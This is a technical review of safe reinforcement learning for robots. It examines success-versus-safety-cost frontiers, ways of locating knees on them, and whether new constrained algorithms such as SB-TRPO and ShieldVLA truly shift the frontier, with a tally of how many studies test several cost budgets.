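The team used 0.2 for its main experiments, and the same result appears in the comparison of seven methods. Picking the best of four settings on the test task probably inflated that result a little. But even if 10 points of it came from luck, removing them would lower SafeDojo's average over sixteen tasks by less than one point.

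### Do collisions cause the failures?

*SafeDojo* argues that avoiding collisions helps the arm complete these tasks. An arm that takes a shortcut past an obstacle may get stuck against it, lose its grip or knock the target away. If so, a weight of 0.1 is too low to prevent such accidents, and raising it to 0.2 improves both safety and success. The trade-off curve can bend backward in this way when contact spoils the task.

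Some evidence suggests that safety measures can also improve task success. In one experiment, task success fell from 60% to 40% when the safety constraint was removed from training, a difference of about two standard errors. Hu and colleagues saw π0.5 knock over obstacles that then hid the object it was supposed to pick up, and their filter raised its success rate. Across the sixteen tasks with obstacles near the target, SafeDojo's policies also hit something more often when they failed, in about 45% of failed episodes compared with 17% of successful ones.

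That last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a robot that can't finish its task keeps moving until time runs out and can collide with things along the way. When Zhang and colleagues tested household robots on practically impossible tasks, FLaRe's average cost was 71.7, compared with 12.4 on ordinary object-finding tasks. The scenes also differed, but the robot had much more opportunity to bump into things. SafeVLA's cost on the impossible tasks was only 2.2, so a robot can also learn to avoid most violations when it fails.

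The argument about spoiled tasks also doesn't explain the half of the sweep where success fell as the weight rose from 0.2 to 0.6. Too much caution or slow learning could explain that drop. Before this training, the model succeeded on the bowl task in 20% of episodes, and half of its successes were safe. The policy whose weight started at 0.6 reached 36% success, which was an improvement but still far behind the best policy. It might have caught up with more updates.

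A simpler possibility is that training is unstable and would give different results if repeated at the same weight. *SafeDojo* partly accepts this, noting that with so few updates, the starting weight affects which episodes the arm practises on early and the course of training. Thananjeyan and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that the starting value of an adaptive multiplier strongly affected the performance of some rival methods. Several training runs at each weight would show how much of the rise and fall is due to the weight. If success still peaked at 0.2, the collision rate in failed episodes could test the paper's explanation, which predicts a higher rate at 0.1 than at 0.2.

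## Whether frontiers have a knee

An engineer who has traced a frontier still has to pick one policy from it. A knee, where the curve turns from steep to flat, looks like a good choice because a safer policy would complete far fewer tasks, and a riskier one would cause more safety violations while completing few extra tasks. Researchers in multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with several conflicting goals, have proposed many formulas for locating a knee. Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2025), in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, review these formulas and report that none is widely accepted.

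### Curvature, distance and exchange rate

One definition puts the knee where the curve bends most sharply. If R(C) is the return or success rate at cost C, the curvature is

κ = |R″| / (1 + R′²)^(3/2),

where R′ is the slope and R″ is how fast the slope changes. *The ‘knee of a curve’* (1999), a military operations research article about investment decisions, gives the point of greatest curvature as one of two mathematical readings of the term.

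The distance rule uses the ends of the curve instead. The engineer rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, joins the two ends with a straight line, and picks the point on the curve farthest above that line. *A Theoretical and Algorithmic Characterization of Bulge Knees* (2015) describes such a point as having good trade-off properties and lying close to the "utopia point", which here would be an impossible policy that combines the highest success and the lowest cost found on the curve.

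*Finding knees in multi-objective optimization* (Branke, Deb and colleagues, 2004) defines a knee as a point where a small improvement in one objective would cause a large deterioration in another. For a robot, this has to hold whether the improvement is in safety or in task success. Otherwise every point on a steep stretch of the curve would qualify, because reducing violations there always loses a lot of success.

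Several methods turn the exchange-rate idea into a number. In one, which Giovannelli and colleagues attribute to Deb and Gupta, the engineer scores every policy under many weightings of task success against safety violations. The knee is the policy that scores highest under the most weightings.

### One curve, several knees

The success rates and costs below are invented. The last two columns show each policy's height above the straight line between the frontier's endpoints, after rescaling. The line is at 45 degrees, so the point highest above it is also the farthest from it.

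| Cost | Success rate | Extra success per unit of cost since the previous policy | Height, sweep to 200 | Height, sweep to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 6 points | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 65% | 3 points | 0.63 | **0.55** |
| 20 | 75% | 1 point | **0.73** | 0.52 |
| 50 | 80% | 0.17 points | 0.66 | 0 |
| 100 | 84% | 0.08 points | 0.47 | – |
| 200 | 86% | 0.02 points | 0 | – |

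By the distance rule, the knee is at a cost of 20 if the sweep runs to 200 and at 10 if it stops at 50. If the engineer also trained a policy with 87% success at a cost of 500, the knee would move to 50.

The knee's location depends on the range of the sweep because the rule compares the local slope with the average slope of the whole sweep. Between costs of 0 and 200, success rises by an average of 0.33 points per unit of cost, and the curve becomes flatter than that after a cost of 20. Between 0 and 50, the average is 1.2 points per unit, and the curve becomes flatter than that after 10. The rule therefore selects the same policy as a fixed penalty weight equal to the average slope, and extending the sweep into the flat region lowers that weight.

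Curvature also depends on units. It can be estimated from the circle that passes through a policy and its two neighbours; the smaller the circle, the sharper the bend. The sharpest bend is at a cost of 5 if the engineer writes success as a fraction (0.50), at 10 if as a percentage (50), and at 20 if both axes are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data* (Fok and Ye, 2024) defines curvature on normalised data, which removes the dependence on units but not on range. On the rescaled curve, the sharpest bend also moves from 20 to 10 when the sweep stops at a cost of 50.

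Counting wins is a little more stable in this example. If the weights on rescaled success and cost add up to 1 and all splits are equally likely, the policy at 20 wins for 42% of splits in the full sweep. It still wins most often in the short sweep, with 33% against 26% for the policy at 10. Without rescaling, the policy at zero cost would win for 94% of splits, because costs run into the hundreds while success never exceeds 1.

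The distance rule also finds a knee on curves that have none. Suppose success rises with the square root of cost, which gives a smooth curve. The rule puts the knee at a quarter of the highest cost tested, so at 25 for a sweep from 0 to 100 and at 50 for a sweep from 0 to 200. On a curve made of two straight pieces that meet at 20, the knee stays at 20 wherever the sweep ends beyond that point. An engineer can therefore check a knee by leaving out the riskiest policies and recalculating it to see whether it moves.

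Measuring height above the line can also miss a knee. Giovannelli and colleagues point out that a knee can lie at or near the end of a frontier. If the safest policy already achieves almost all the available success, it is the natural choice, but its height is zero because the line passes through it.

How far a sweep should run is partly a matter of judgement. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp (2026), in *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making*, note that frontiers are often extremely steep or flat near their ends, where a small gain in one objective requires a large loss in another. They consider these regions of limited interest to decision-makers. Leaving them out would save training runs, but the choice of cutoff also influences where the knee appears.

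### Knees in the published sweeps

Among the curves Spoor and colleagues traced, the one for PointCircle bends clearly near a cost of 20, though the actual bend may be at a lower cost. The policies they trained at a single fixed weight returned 45.2 at a cost of 4.8, while an adaptive multiplier returned 46.1 at a cost of 23.4. The fixed weight thus had almost four fifths less cost and only about 2% less return, which suggests that the steep stretch lies mostly below a cost of 5.

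Smoothing could account for the difference. Suppose three neighbouring penalty weights give returns of 25, 45 and 47 at costs of 1, 5 and 60. These points have a sharp corner at a cost of 5, but their average is a return of 39 at a cost of 22. A curve drawn through such averages would bend more gently, and at a higher cost, than one drawn through the individual points.

PointButton's curve is nearly straight, so it has no meaningful knee. The distance rule would still select some point on it, probably one where a few training runs went well. The Hopper's curve has a knee near 25, where it turns from steep to flat. Its other bend, near 300, is not a knee because the curve turns from flat to steep there.

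The manipulation sweeps are too sparse to show a knee. SafeVLA's has three budgets, and SafeDojo's has four starting weights whose results don't form an ordinary trade-off curve. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, has a similar limitation. It tested a penalised version of PPO with penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 on the easiest level of each task, and found that lower cost required giving up reward and that the results were highly sensitive to the weight. But under the distance rule, only the middle two of four points can be the knee, so this sweep gives little evidence of where a bend lies.

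### How many runs a knee needs

A bend exists if a policy performs better than the straight line between its neighbours. Call its height above that line g, and suppose that returns from repeated training runs have a standard deviation of σ. With n runs at each of three evenly spaced costs, the height has a standard error of σ√(1.5/n). For the bend to be at least two standard errors high,

n ≥ 6(σ/g)².

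If success varies by 10 percentage points between runs, detecting a bend 10 points high takes at least 6 runs per setting, and detecting one 5 points high takes at least 24. Even with that many runs, the measured bend would fall short of two standard errors in about half of experiments. Doubling the number of runs raises the chance of detecting it to about 80%.

Spoor and colleagues' ten runs per setting support a bend much better for Walker2d than for the Hopper, where they are barely enough. For the Hopper, the return at a cost of 25 is about 370 above the straight line between the results at costs of 6 and 358. The standard error is about 180, because returns at the strictest setting varied so much. The same calculation for Walker2d, at costs of 3, 23 and 410, gives a height of about 380 with a standard error of only 35. Both calculations ignore the scatter in cost and combine results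 from fixed weights and adaptive multipliers.

Three points can show that a curve bends, but not whether it bends sharply at a corner or steadily along its length. Telling these apart takes at least five points, which give two slopes on each side of the supposed knee. The spacing of the points limits how precisely the engineer can locate the knee. In the invented table, the policy at 20 has neighbours at 10 and 50, so the true knee could be anywhere between them. To locate a knee between costs of 5 and 200 to within about a factor of two, the engineer would need about seven settings, such as 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 200.

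It is therefore reasonable to require at least five settings, with about ten runs each, to claim a knee, and at least seven to locate it. Seven settings would take 70 runs, compared with the 250 that Spoor and colleagues used for each curve. But engineers choose budgets or penalty weights, not achieved costs, so they may need extra runs to fill gaps around the knee.

### Whether to operate at the knee

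Branke and colleagues argued in 2004 that knees are the most interesting solutions on a frontier. Their reasoning is attractive when nobody knows exactly how much a violation matters. In the invented example, the policy at a cost of 20 is the best choice under a wide range of weightings, so an engineer with only a rough idea of the right weighting would probably do well to choose it. Moving to a cost of 10 would lose 10 points of success, and moving to 50 would add 30 units of cost for only 5 more points.

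However, the rescaling implies a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. The distance rule allows up to 303 units of cost for each additional completed task when the sweep runs to 200, but only 83 when it stops at 50. If a unit is one time step in contact with an obstacle, an engineer who changes where the sweep ends changes the acceptable contact per additional task by a factor of more than three, without learning anything about the damage it does. The curve would also be the same whether the robot was brushing against a curtain or pressing on someone's hand.

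If the application sets a limit on harm, the engineer should choose the policy by that limit, not by the knee. With a maximum average cost of 5, the engineer has to run the policy with 50% success, although the policy at the knee reaches 75%. With a maximum of 100, choosing the knee gives up 9 percentage points of success, and there is no reason to do that if safety requirements saturate, as Ray and colleagues thought.

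*ContactRL* (2025), which trains a robot for work that involves touching people, sets a fixed limit of this kind, a contact force of 50 newtons. The robot exceeded the limit in 52% of trials when it was rewarded only for reaching its target. Adding a reward for gentle contact reduced this to 13% without changing the task reward or completion time, so this improvement required no trade-off. A version that also discouraged jerky movement and abrupt approaches reduced the rate to 0.2%, and the researchers chose that version as the most balanced.

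The force limit is independent of the curve's shape, but it doesn't determine how often the robot may exceed it. A violation rate of 0.2% means two excessive contacts in every 1,000 trials. If the application allows only one, the policy is unacceptable, however well it balances success and safety.

Engineers can also put safety first without naming an exact limit. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) varies how far a controller may relax its safety constraints and plots arm-tracking performance against safety. Beyond some point, more caution worsens tracking without improving safety. The researchers recommend the setting with the best tracking among those in the safest region. This setting can differ from the knee, because it rules out giving up any safety for better tracking, even when a small loss of safety would improve tracking a lot. The frontiers also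 varied a lot between tasks, so a setting that worked well for one did not carry over to others.

A knee is most useful when the people responsible for safety are still negotiating the limit. If they are considering a maximum cost of 10 and the curve has a well-supported knee at 20, they should know that raising the limit to 20 would let the robot complete many more tasks. If they are considering 50, they should know that lowering it to 20 would greatly reduce harm with little loss of task success. *The 'knee of a curve'* similarly concluded in 1999 that a knee gives useful clues for comparing investments but is "by no means conclusive".

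## How far the frontier shifts between algorithms

The knees and slopes described so far come from policies trained with one algorithm. Papers that propose new algorithms usually claim, in effect, to have shifted the whole frontier. To check this, a reader needs to know how much of the improvement the old algorithm could have achieved with a different budget.

### Two rules for updating the multiplier

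Spoor and colleagues compared two rules for updating an adaptive multiplier, λ. The gradient rule is the basic one described earlier, with a step size of 0.035. After each round of training, the PID rule calculates λ from scratch using three quantities: the amount by which cost currently exceeds its limit, the running total of past excesses, and the latest rise in cost. The researchers weighted the first two by 0.0001 each and left out the third.

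On PointGoal with a budget of 10, the PID rule gave an average return of 22.34 at a safety cost of 27.47, almost three times the budget. The gradient rule returned only 6.62, at a cost of 9.06. With a budget of 25, however, the gradient rule returned 22.83 at a cost of 25.52, slightly better than the first PID result on both axes. The PID rule's 15.7-point advantage at a budget of 10 is therefore not evidence that it shifts the frontier.

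The policy probably exceeds its safety budget under the PID rule because the rule's step sizes are small. If the rule updates λ once per 20,000 time steps, or 1,750 times in a run, and the policy is over budget by 20 units on average, the running total raises λ to about 3.5 by the end of training. That is still below the fixed weight of 4.67 that Spoor and colleagues chose for this budget. With the same average excess, the gradient rule would raise λ from its starting value of 1 to 4.67 in six updates.

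The study compares the PID rule with the gradient rule sixteen times, at two budgets on each of eight tasks. In eleven comparisons, the rule with the higher return also had the higher cost. The PID rule had both a higher return and a lower cost in three, and the gradient rule did in two. The clearest of these five is PointPush at a budget of 25, where the PID rule had a return of 5.49 and a cost of 20.4, and the gradient rule had a return of 4.38 and a cost of 25.4. The difference in cost is about four standard errors, but the difference in return is only one.

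Spoor and colleagues conclude that neither rule is always better, and that the better choice can change with the budget even within one task. They pick winners only from policies whose average cost is within the budget. On PointGoal with a budget of 25, this strict cutoff excludes a policy with a cost of 25.48 as well as one with a cost of 30.84.

The choice of learning algorithm used with the multiplier may matter more. In a preliminary test on PointCircle, the researchers trained SAC, which reuses stored experience, at 15 penalty weights with five runs each. PPO, which learns only from fresh experience, had the better trade-off. However, the learning rate for SAC's policy network was one-sixtieth of PPO's, so some of the gap may come from tuning.

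### Comparing whole curves

The most direct way to compare two algorithms is by their return at the same rate of safety violations. Their policies rarely have the same rate, so the reader has to interpolate between two policies from one algorithm. Linear interpolation is fair because an engineer can reach any point on the line by alternating between those two policies. The result applies only at that rate, and interpolation is impossible if each algorithm was trained only once.

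Comparing algorithms by their safety cost at equal success is more natural when the job requires a certain success rate. But this comparison is unreliable where the curve is flat. On the Hopper, for example, the gradient rule gave almost the same return at safety costs of 25 and 358.

The curves can cross, so the winner in either comparison can change from one point to another. For example, two hypothetical algorithms, P and Q, could each be trained at a strict and a loose setting.

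| Algorithm | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% success at cost 5 | 60% success at cost 20 |
| Q | 40% success at cost 10 | 80% success at cost 30 |

P is the better choice at a budget of 10, and Q is better at 30. The better algorithm also depends on the budget in the Hopper results. The gradient rule was better on both axes at a budget of 25 and the PID rule was better on both at 400, although neither difference in return is large compared with the variation between runs.

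Hypervolume reduces a whole curve to one number. It is the area of the plot that an algorithm's policies dominate, measured out to a reference point that the researcher chooses. Suppose the reference point is a cost of 50 and a success rate of zero. P offers 50% success for costs from 5 to 20 and 60% from 20 to 50, so its hypervolume is

50 × 15 + 60 × 30 = 2,550.

For Q it is 40 × 20 + 80 × 20 = 2,400, so P ranks higher. If the researcher moves the reference point to a cost of 100, P scores 5,550 and Q scores 6,400, so Q ranks higher even though the policies are the same.

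An algorithm can also gain hypervolume just by having more points. Suppose someone trains a third Q policy with 60% success at a cost of 20, halfway between the other two. An engineer could already get those averages by alternating between the two existing policies, but the third policy still raises Q's hypervolume from 2,400 to 2,600 with the reference point at 50, which puts Q ahead of P. A study that runs its own method at several settings but each rival at only one gives its method this advantage. Joining the points with straight lines before measuring the area would remove the advantage in this example.

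### Ratios of performance to safety

The ratio (successes + 1) / (violations + 1), which Thananjeyan and colleagues used to tune Recovery RL, favours cautious policies. It also depends heavily on luck when violations are rare. Suppose a robot succeeds in 60 of 100 episodes and has a 1% chance of a violation in each. It has a 37% chance of no violations, for a score of 61, and a 37% chance of exactly one, which halves the score to 30.5.

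Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use a ratio with the opposite bias. They take the percentage reductions in cost and return relative to an unconstrained policy, and divide the first by the second. On a frontier that flattens at the risky end, the first reductions in cost lose the least return, so the ratio is highest for policies that are barely safer than the unconstrained one.

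In the CarPush2 task, a car must push a box to a goal while avoiding hazards. The unconstrained policy returned 1.50 at a safety cost of 245. A policy that returned 1.15 at a cost of 179 scored 1.16, while the paper's own method, SafeQIL, returned −0.62 at a cost of 57 and scored 0.54. An engineer who needed a cost below 100 could not use the higher-scoring policy. Percentage losses in return are also unstable here because the unconstrained return is so close to zero, so a return of −9.05 counts as a loss of 703%.

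Ma and colleagues judge a result by how high its return is and how close its cost is to the budget. On CarGoal, a car version of PointGoal with a budget of 25, their method's cost of 26.9 therefore counts as better than a rival's 21.0, even though only the rival stayed within the budget.

### Differences at matched cost

CarPush2 also provides a comparison at nearly equal cost. SafeQIL learns from 40 recorded human drives, none of which broke a rule, without being given the cost. A second network estimates whether the car's situation resembles those in the recordings. If the situation doesn't, training penalizes the car and limits the estimated value of any action there. VICRL, an earlier method, uses the recordings to infer the hidden rule and then trains a policy to obey it. Papadopoulos and Vouros report a return of −0.62 ± 0.65 at a cost of 57.2 ± 30.0 for SafeQIL, and −9.05 ± 8.58 at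 55.8 ± 71.5 for VICRL.

Changing the budget could not explain a gap of 8.4 in return at almost the same cost, but the gap could be due to chance. Each method had only three training runs, so the gap has a standard error of about 5. Even if the gap is real, neither policy is worth using, because both are worse than leaving the car parked. A parked car would have a return of about zero and, if it started clear of the hazards, little or no cost. The human driver averaged a return of 7.46 with no violations.

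The order reverses on PointCircle2, a harder version of the circle task. VICRL had a return of 26.3 and a safety cost of 5.5, while SafeQIL had a return of 27.1 and a safety cost of 29.3. The returns are about equal, but VICRL's cost is less than a fifth of SafeQIL's, a difference of nearly five standard errors.

Access to the cost signal seems to matter more than the choice between these two methods. On PointGoal, SafeQIL achieved a return of 5.3 at a cost of 34.2. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, PPO with an adaptive multiplier, which, unlike SafeQIL, receives the cost signal, achieved a return of 23.3 at a cost of 33.5.

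The evidence of a shift is stronger on the harder, level-2 versions of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In *SB-TRPO*, Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) aim for no violations. At each update, their method calculates the policy change that would raise reward most and the one that would cut cost most, then blends the two, keeping at least 75% of the largest cost reduction available. They compared it with eleven other constrained algorithms, all with a cost budget of zero. On the level-2 goal task with the Point robot, SB-TRPO returned 2.4 ± 0.6 at a cost of 18 ± 6. TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines an adaptive multiplier with an older training algorithm, returned 0.11 ± 0.35 at a cost of 17 ± 9. With five runs each, the difference in return is over seven standard errors.

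As Kanwar and colleagues point out, the multiplier never decreases under a zero budget, which may have limited TRPO-Lagrangian's return. With a budget of 17, TRPO-Lagrangian might have earned a higher return at a cost of 17.

At least part of the gap would have disappeared if a rival algorithm had been run in only some episodes. FOCOPS, another rival in the same study, returned 6.5 at a cost of 88. Running it in about a fifth of episodes and leaving the robot parked in the rest would return about 1.3 on average at a cost of 18, assuming a parked robot has no cost. This would reduce SB-TRPO's lead from 2.3 to about 1.1.

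Kanwar and colleagues also varied the 75% setting between 60% and 90% on two tasks. When return was plotted against the share of episodes without a violation, their policies fell along a nearly straight line, and most of the rivals were below it. This is better evidence than a comparison of two policies, though each rival had only one budget.

Kanwar and colleagues also tested SB-TRPO with critics, networks that predict future reward and safety cost, but left them out of the main version because they raised the cost. On the goal task, the version with critics earned a reward of 5.0 at a cost of 25. Running that version in 72% of episodes and leaving the robot parked in the rest would earn 3.6 at a cost of 18, compared with 2.4 for the version without critics. Measured by average cost, leaving out the critics made the robot more cautious but did not improve the frontier.

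SB-TRPO did not always lead. When a swimming robot had to stay under a speed limit, the algorithm P3O earned a return of 110 with a safety cost of 0.22, while SB-TRPO earned 49 with a safety cost of 0.87. But SB-TRPO completed 98% of episodes without a violation, compared with 88% for P3O, so the ranking depends on which measure of safety the engineer uses.

Matching costs is much easier with a policy that accepts any cost limit, such as the Constrained Decision Transformer from 2023, because a researcher can change the limit without retraining. The version trained without relabelled episodes exceeded its limit, so comparing its return with the full version's at the same limit would repeat the mistake in the PID example. A researcher could instead lower the limit for that version until the two achieved costs matched.

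### Adapting the budget during training

Some algorithms start with a loose safety constraint and tighten it during training, so that the robot learns the task before the constraint becomes strict. Yang (2023), in *Exploring Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision Making*, tightened the constraint whenever the policy could easily meet the current one. On most of the Safety Gym tasks tested, this method achieved higher final returns than PPO with an ordinary adaptive multiplier and met the constraint about equally well.

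In a simulated driving test, the gap in return widened as the required speed rose. But at 5 metres per second, the method that gradually tightens the constraint could not find a safe policy, so its higher return at that speed is not evidence that the frontier shifted.

Yang also developed a method in which the learned policy only chooses the next place to go, while a separate planner finds a safe path there. Yang varied a setting called ε′ and plotted the resulting rewards and costs alongside those of other methods. In a test where a real Franka arm had to push a box to a goal around marked hazards, Yang's method had a higher success rate than TRPO-Lagrangian, and both had zero cost. Because the costs were equal, the gain can't be a move along the measured curve, although one method may still have come closer to a violation than the other.

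In 2024 Ma and colleagues automated the tightening of the cost budget. Their method alternates between raising return and cutting cost, and uses the cost reached in each round as the next budget. If the process settles at the wrong cost, a further step moves the budget towards the one the engineer wanted.

On PointGoal this method returned 22.4 ± 1.3 at a cost of 26.7, compared with 17.2 ± 3.1 at 26.4 for CPO. The gain may come mainly from IPO, the algorithm the method builds on, rather than from adapting the budget. IPO applies a penalty that grows without limit as the cost approaches the budget. With a fixed budget, it returned 20.8 ± 2.6 at a cost of 27.9, achieving about two thirds of the gain over CPO. The rest of the gain is within the scatter between runs. On CarGoal, adapting the budget raised the return only from 25.5 to 26.5, which is also within the scatter.

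On the quadruped, the adaptive method scored 0.93 and IPO with fixed budgets scored 0.85. The adaptive method also had higher costs on all three constraints that mattered, for example 1.44 versus 0.94 for abrupt motor commands. These costs were all within budget, but the adaptive method may have scored higher partly because it used more of the budget.

### The size of a shift

The table pairs policies with similar costs. Each range is the difference plus or minus two standard errors, calculated from the published variation between training runs. These ranges are too narrow for studies with so few runs, especially the SafeQIL comparison. The last column divides the difference by the larger of the two policies' standard deviations between runs.

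| Task | Higher return | Lower return | Difference (range) | Difference relative to run-to-run scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, level 1 | Adaptive budget, 22.4 at cost 26.7 | CPO, 17.2 at 26.4 | 5.2 (2.2 to 8.2) | 1.7 |
| PointGoal, level 1 | Adaptive budget, 22.4 at 26.7 | IPO, 20.8 at 27.9 | 1.6 (−1.0 to 4.2) | 0.6 |
| CarGoal, level 1 | Adaptive budget, 26.5 at 26.9 | IPO, 25.5 at 27.5 | 1.0 (−1.5 to 3.4) | 0.4 |
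| PointGoal, level 2 | SB-TRPO, 2.4 at 18 | TRPO-Lagrangian, 0.1 at 17 | 2.3 (1.7 to 2.9) | 3.8 |
| CarPush, level 2 | SB-TRPO, 0.53 at 14 | C3PO, 0.08 at 12 | 0.45 (0.25 to 0.65) | 2.8 |
| CarPush, level 2 | SafeQIL, −0.6 at 57 | VICRL, −9.1 at 56 | 8.4 (−1.5 to 18.4) | 1.0 |

The differences between algorithms range from about 0.4 to 4 times the scatter between runs. These figures probably overstate a typical shift, because every winning algorithm in the table was proposed by the study that tested it. For differences at the low end, an engineer could gain as much by training the old algorithm several times and keeping the best policy.

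On PointGoal, changing the budget has a larger effect than changing the algorithm. Raising the gradient rule's budget from 10 to 25 added 16.2 to the return, while the differences between algorithms on the level-1 task were 1.6 and 5.2, about a tenth and a third as much. The algorithm matters more where the trade-off curve is flat. On Hopper, raising the gradient rule's budget from 25 to 400 added almost nothing, so even a modest improvement in the algorithm would have a larger effect.

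The slope also shows how closely costs must match when comparing algorithms. On PointGoal, return rises by about one per unit of cost between the gradient rule's two results, so a cost difference of about five units could produce a lead of 5.2 without any shift in the frontier. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, five algorithms with the same budget on this task differed by more than that, with costs from 26.4 to 33.5.

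The details of training can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Ma and colleagues and Spoor and colleagues both trained PPO with an adaptive multiplier on PointCircle, using the same software library and a cost budget of 25. Ma and colleagues got an average return of 24.8 at a cost of 92, while Spoor and colleagues, using the gradient rule, got 41.8 at a cost of 20. The gap of 17 in return is larger than any shift between algorithms in the table. Spoor and colleagues' rescaling of reward and cost may be one reason for it.

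## How many studies report a curve and how many a single point

Ma and colleagues compared their algorithm with its rivals at a single budget, and so did Kanwar and colleagues. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web turned up no published count of how many safe reinforcement learning studies test more than one budget.

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) comes closest to a count of how many studies report a curve and how many a single point. It examines nine groups of methods for large pretrained robot models. For seven of them, neither the main papers nor the public supplements contained identifiable counts for safety, human intervention and recovery. A study that doesn't count violations can't report even one point on the curve.

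### A tally of 17 studies

The tally below covers 17 control studies, nearly all on simulated robots. They came from arXiv searches about how safe reinforcement learning sets thresholds and measures violations. The search wording favoured papers that test several thresholds, so the proportions describe only this sample. Each count is the number of budgets or penalty weights in a study's passages on evaluation. It is a minimum, because the rest of the paper may include more.

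The tally leaves out two benchmark suites with adjustable limits, *CRAX* (2026) and *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), because it was unclear how many limits they tested. It also leaves out *COptiDICE* (2022), which tested five limits, but on small randomly generated problems instead of robots. Those problems take so little compute to solve that each result is an average over 10,000 runs.

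Ten of the 17 studies used one setting, but most had no budget to vary. Zhao and colleagues gave their constrained algorithms a target cost of zero. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also aimed for no violations. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an episode as safe only if every state in it satisfies every constraint, and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a failure criterion instead of a budget. *SafeExplorer* (2026) and *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) count falls or violations during training. Fan and colleagues mostly scored models that other groups had already trained. Only Ji and colleagues and *ShieldVLA* chose a positive budget for each task, and neither reported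 results at any other budget.

The remaining seven studies are *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which introduced the FOCOPS algorithm; *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025); *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025); *TraCeS* (2025); *OmniPiano* (2026); and two studies, one by Li and colleagues and one by Spoor and colleagues.

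| Study | Year | Settings tested | Mentions a Pareto frontier or improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* | 2022 | One (zero cost) | Not found |
| Ji and colleagues | 2023 | One | Not found |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2023 | One (zero cost) | Not found |
| *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* | 2025 | One (zero violations) | Not found |
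| *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* | 2025 | One | Not found |
| *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* | 2026 | One (failure criterion) | Not found |
| *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* | 2026 | One (hard constraints) | Not found |
| *SafeExplorer* | 2026 | One | Not found |
| Fan and colleagues | 2026 | One (no budget) | Not found |
| *ShieldVLA* | 2026 | One per environment | Yes |
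| *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* | 2020 | Three | Not found |
| *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* | 2025 | Three | Not found |
| *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* | 2025 | Two | Not found |
| *TraCeS* | 2025 | Two | Not found |
| Li and colleagues | 2026 | Two | Not found |
| Spoor and colleagues | 2025 | 25 weights, plus two budgets | Yes |
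| *OmniPiano* | 2026 | Four | Not found |

Ten studies tested one setting, five tested two or three, and two tested four or more. Of the nine that clearly had a positive budget to vary, seven tested more than one budget. But at least five of those seven reported the extra budgets in an appendix, and their main comparisons appear to use one budget per task.

### What the extra budgets revealed

The appendices contain results that can't be inferred from the main comparisons. In *Semi-gradient DICE*, which trains policies from recordings, the achieved cost of the paper's own method fell as the cost limit tightened, but the cost of some rival algorithms rose.

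In *OmniPiano*, simulated robot hands play the piano under a limit on actuator power. With the algorithm CPO, the hands pressed the keys less accurately at limits of 4.32 and 14.4 than at the looser limits of 43.2 and 144, as expected. With another algorithm, CUP, final accuracy was lowest at the loosest limit. Each setting had only three training runs, so this reversal may be due to chance.

Li and colleagues normally choose a separate budget for each task, but they also tested a budget of 20 on every task. On the goal task, returns still ranged from 5.8 to 24.3 across four methods. On the pushing and button tasks, every method had a return below 3, which the researchers describe as too close to zero to tell the methods apart. A study that used only this budget would therefore have provided little evidence about which method is better at those two tasks.

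### ShieldVLA's five environments

*ShieldVLA*, from September 2026, trains a safety critic to estimate whether a robot can still avoid every violation after taking a proposed action. If the critic rates the action as safe, the policy is trained only on the task reward. Otherwise, training leaves out the task reward and pushes the policy towards actions that the critic rates as safer. An adaptive multiplier sets how strong that push is.

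The paper describes an evaluation of the safety–reward Pareto frontier but reports one operating point per method in each of five simulated environments. One has a simple car seen from above (Dubins-VL), one has a small wheeled robot (TurtleBot-Nav), two are household tasks from Safety-CHORES, and in the last a Franka arm reaches past a cylinder. The main baseline is SafeVLA. Another, VisionCBF, filters the actions of an already trained policy.

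| Environment | ShieldVLA's budget | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 3.0 | 22%, cost 2.66 | 18%, cost 1.31 | 32%, cost 1.3 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 3.0 | 34%, cost 14.6 | 38%, cost 12.1 | 54%, cost 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | 2.32 | 59%, cost 1.82 | 24%, cost 1.22 | 68%, cost 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 8.67 | 34%, cost 8.98 | 18%, cost 6.34 | 49%, cost 5.50 |
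| Franka-Reach | 2.0 | 34%, cost 13.4 | 29%, cost 6.8 | 45%, cost 3.50 |

ShieldVLA has higher success and lower cost than SafeVLA in all five results. The paper reports an average cost reduction of 57%, but the five reductions average 47%, and the reduction in total cost is 55%. The cost difference is least certain on Safety-CHORES Nav, where it is 0.38 and the standard deviation across ShieldVLA's three training runs is 0.23. The paper gives no standard deviation for SafeVLA.

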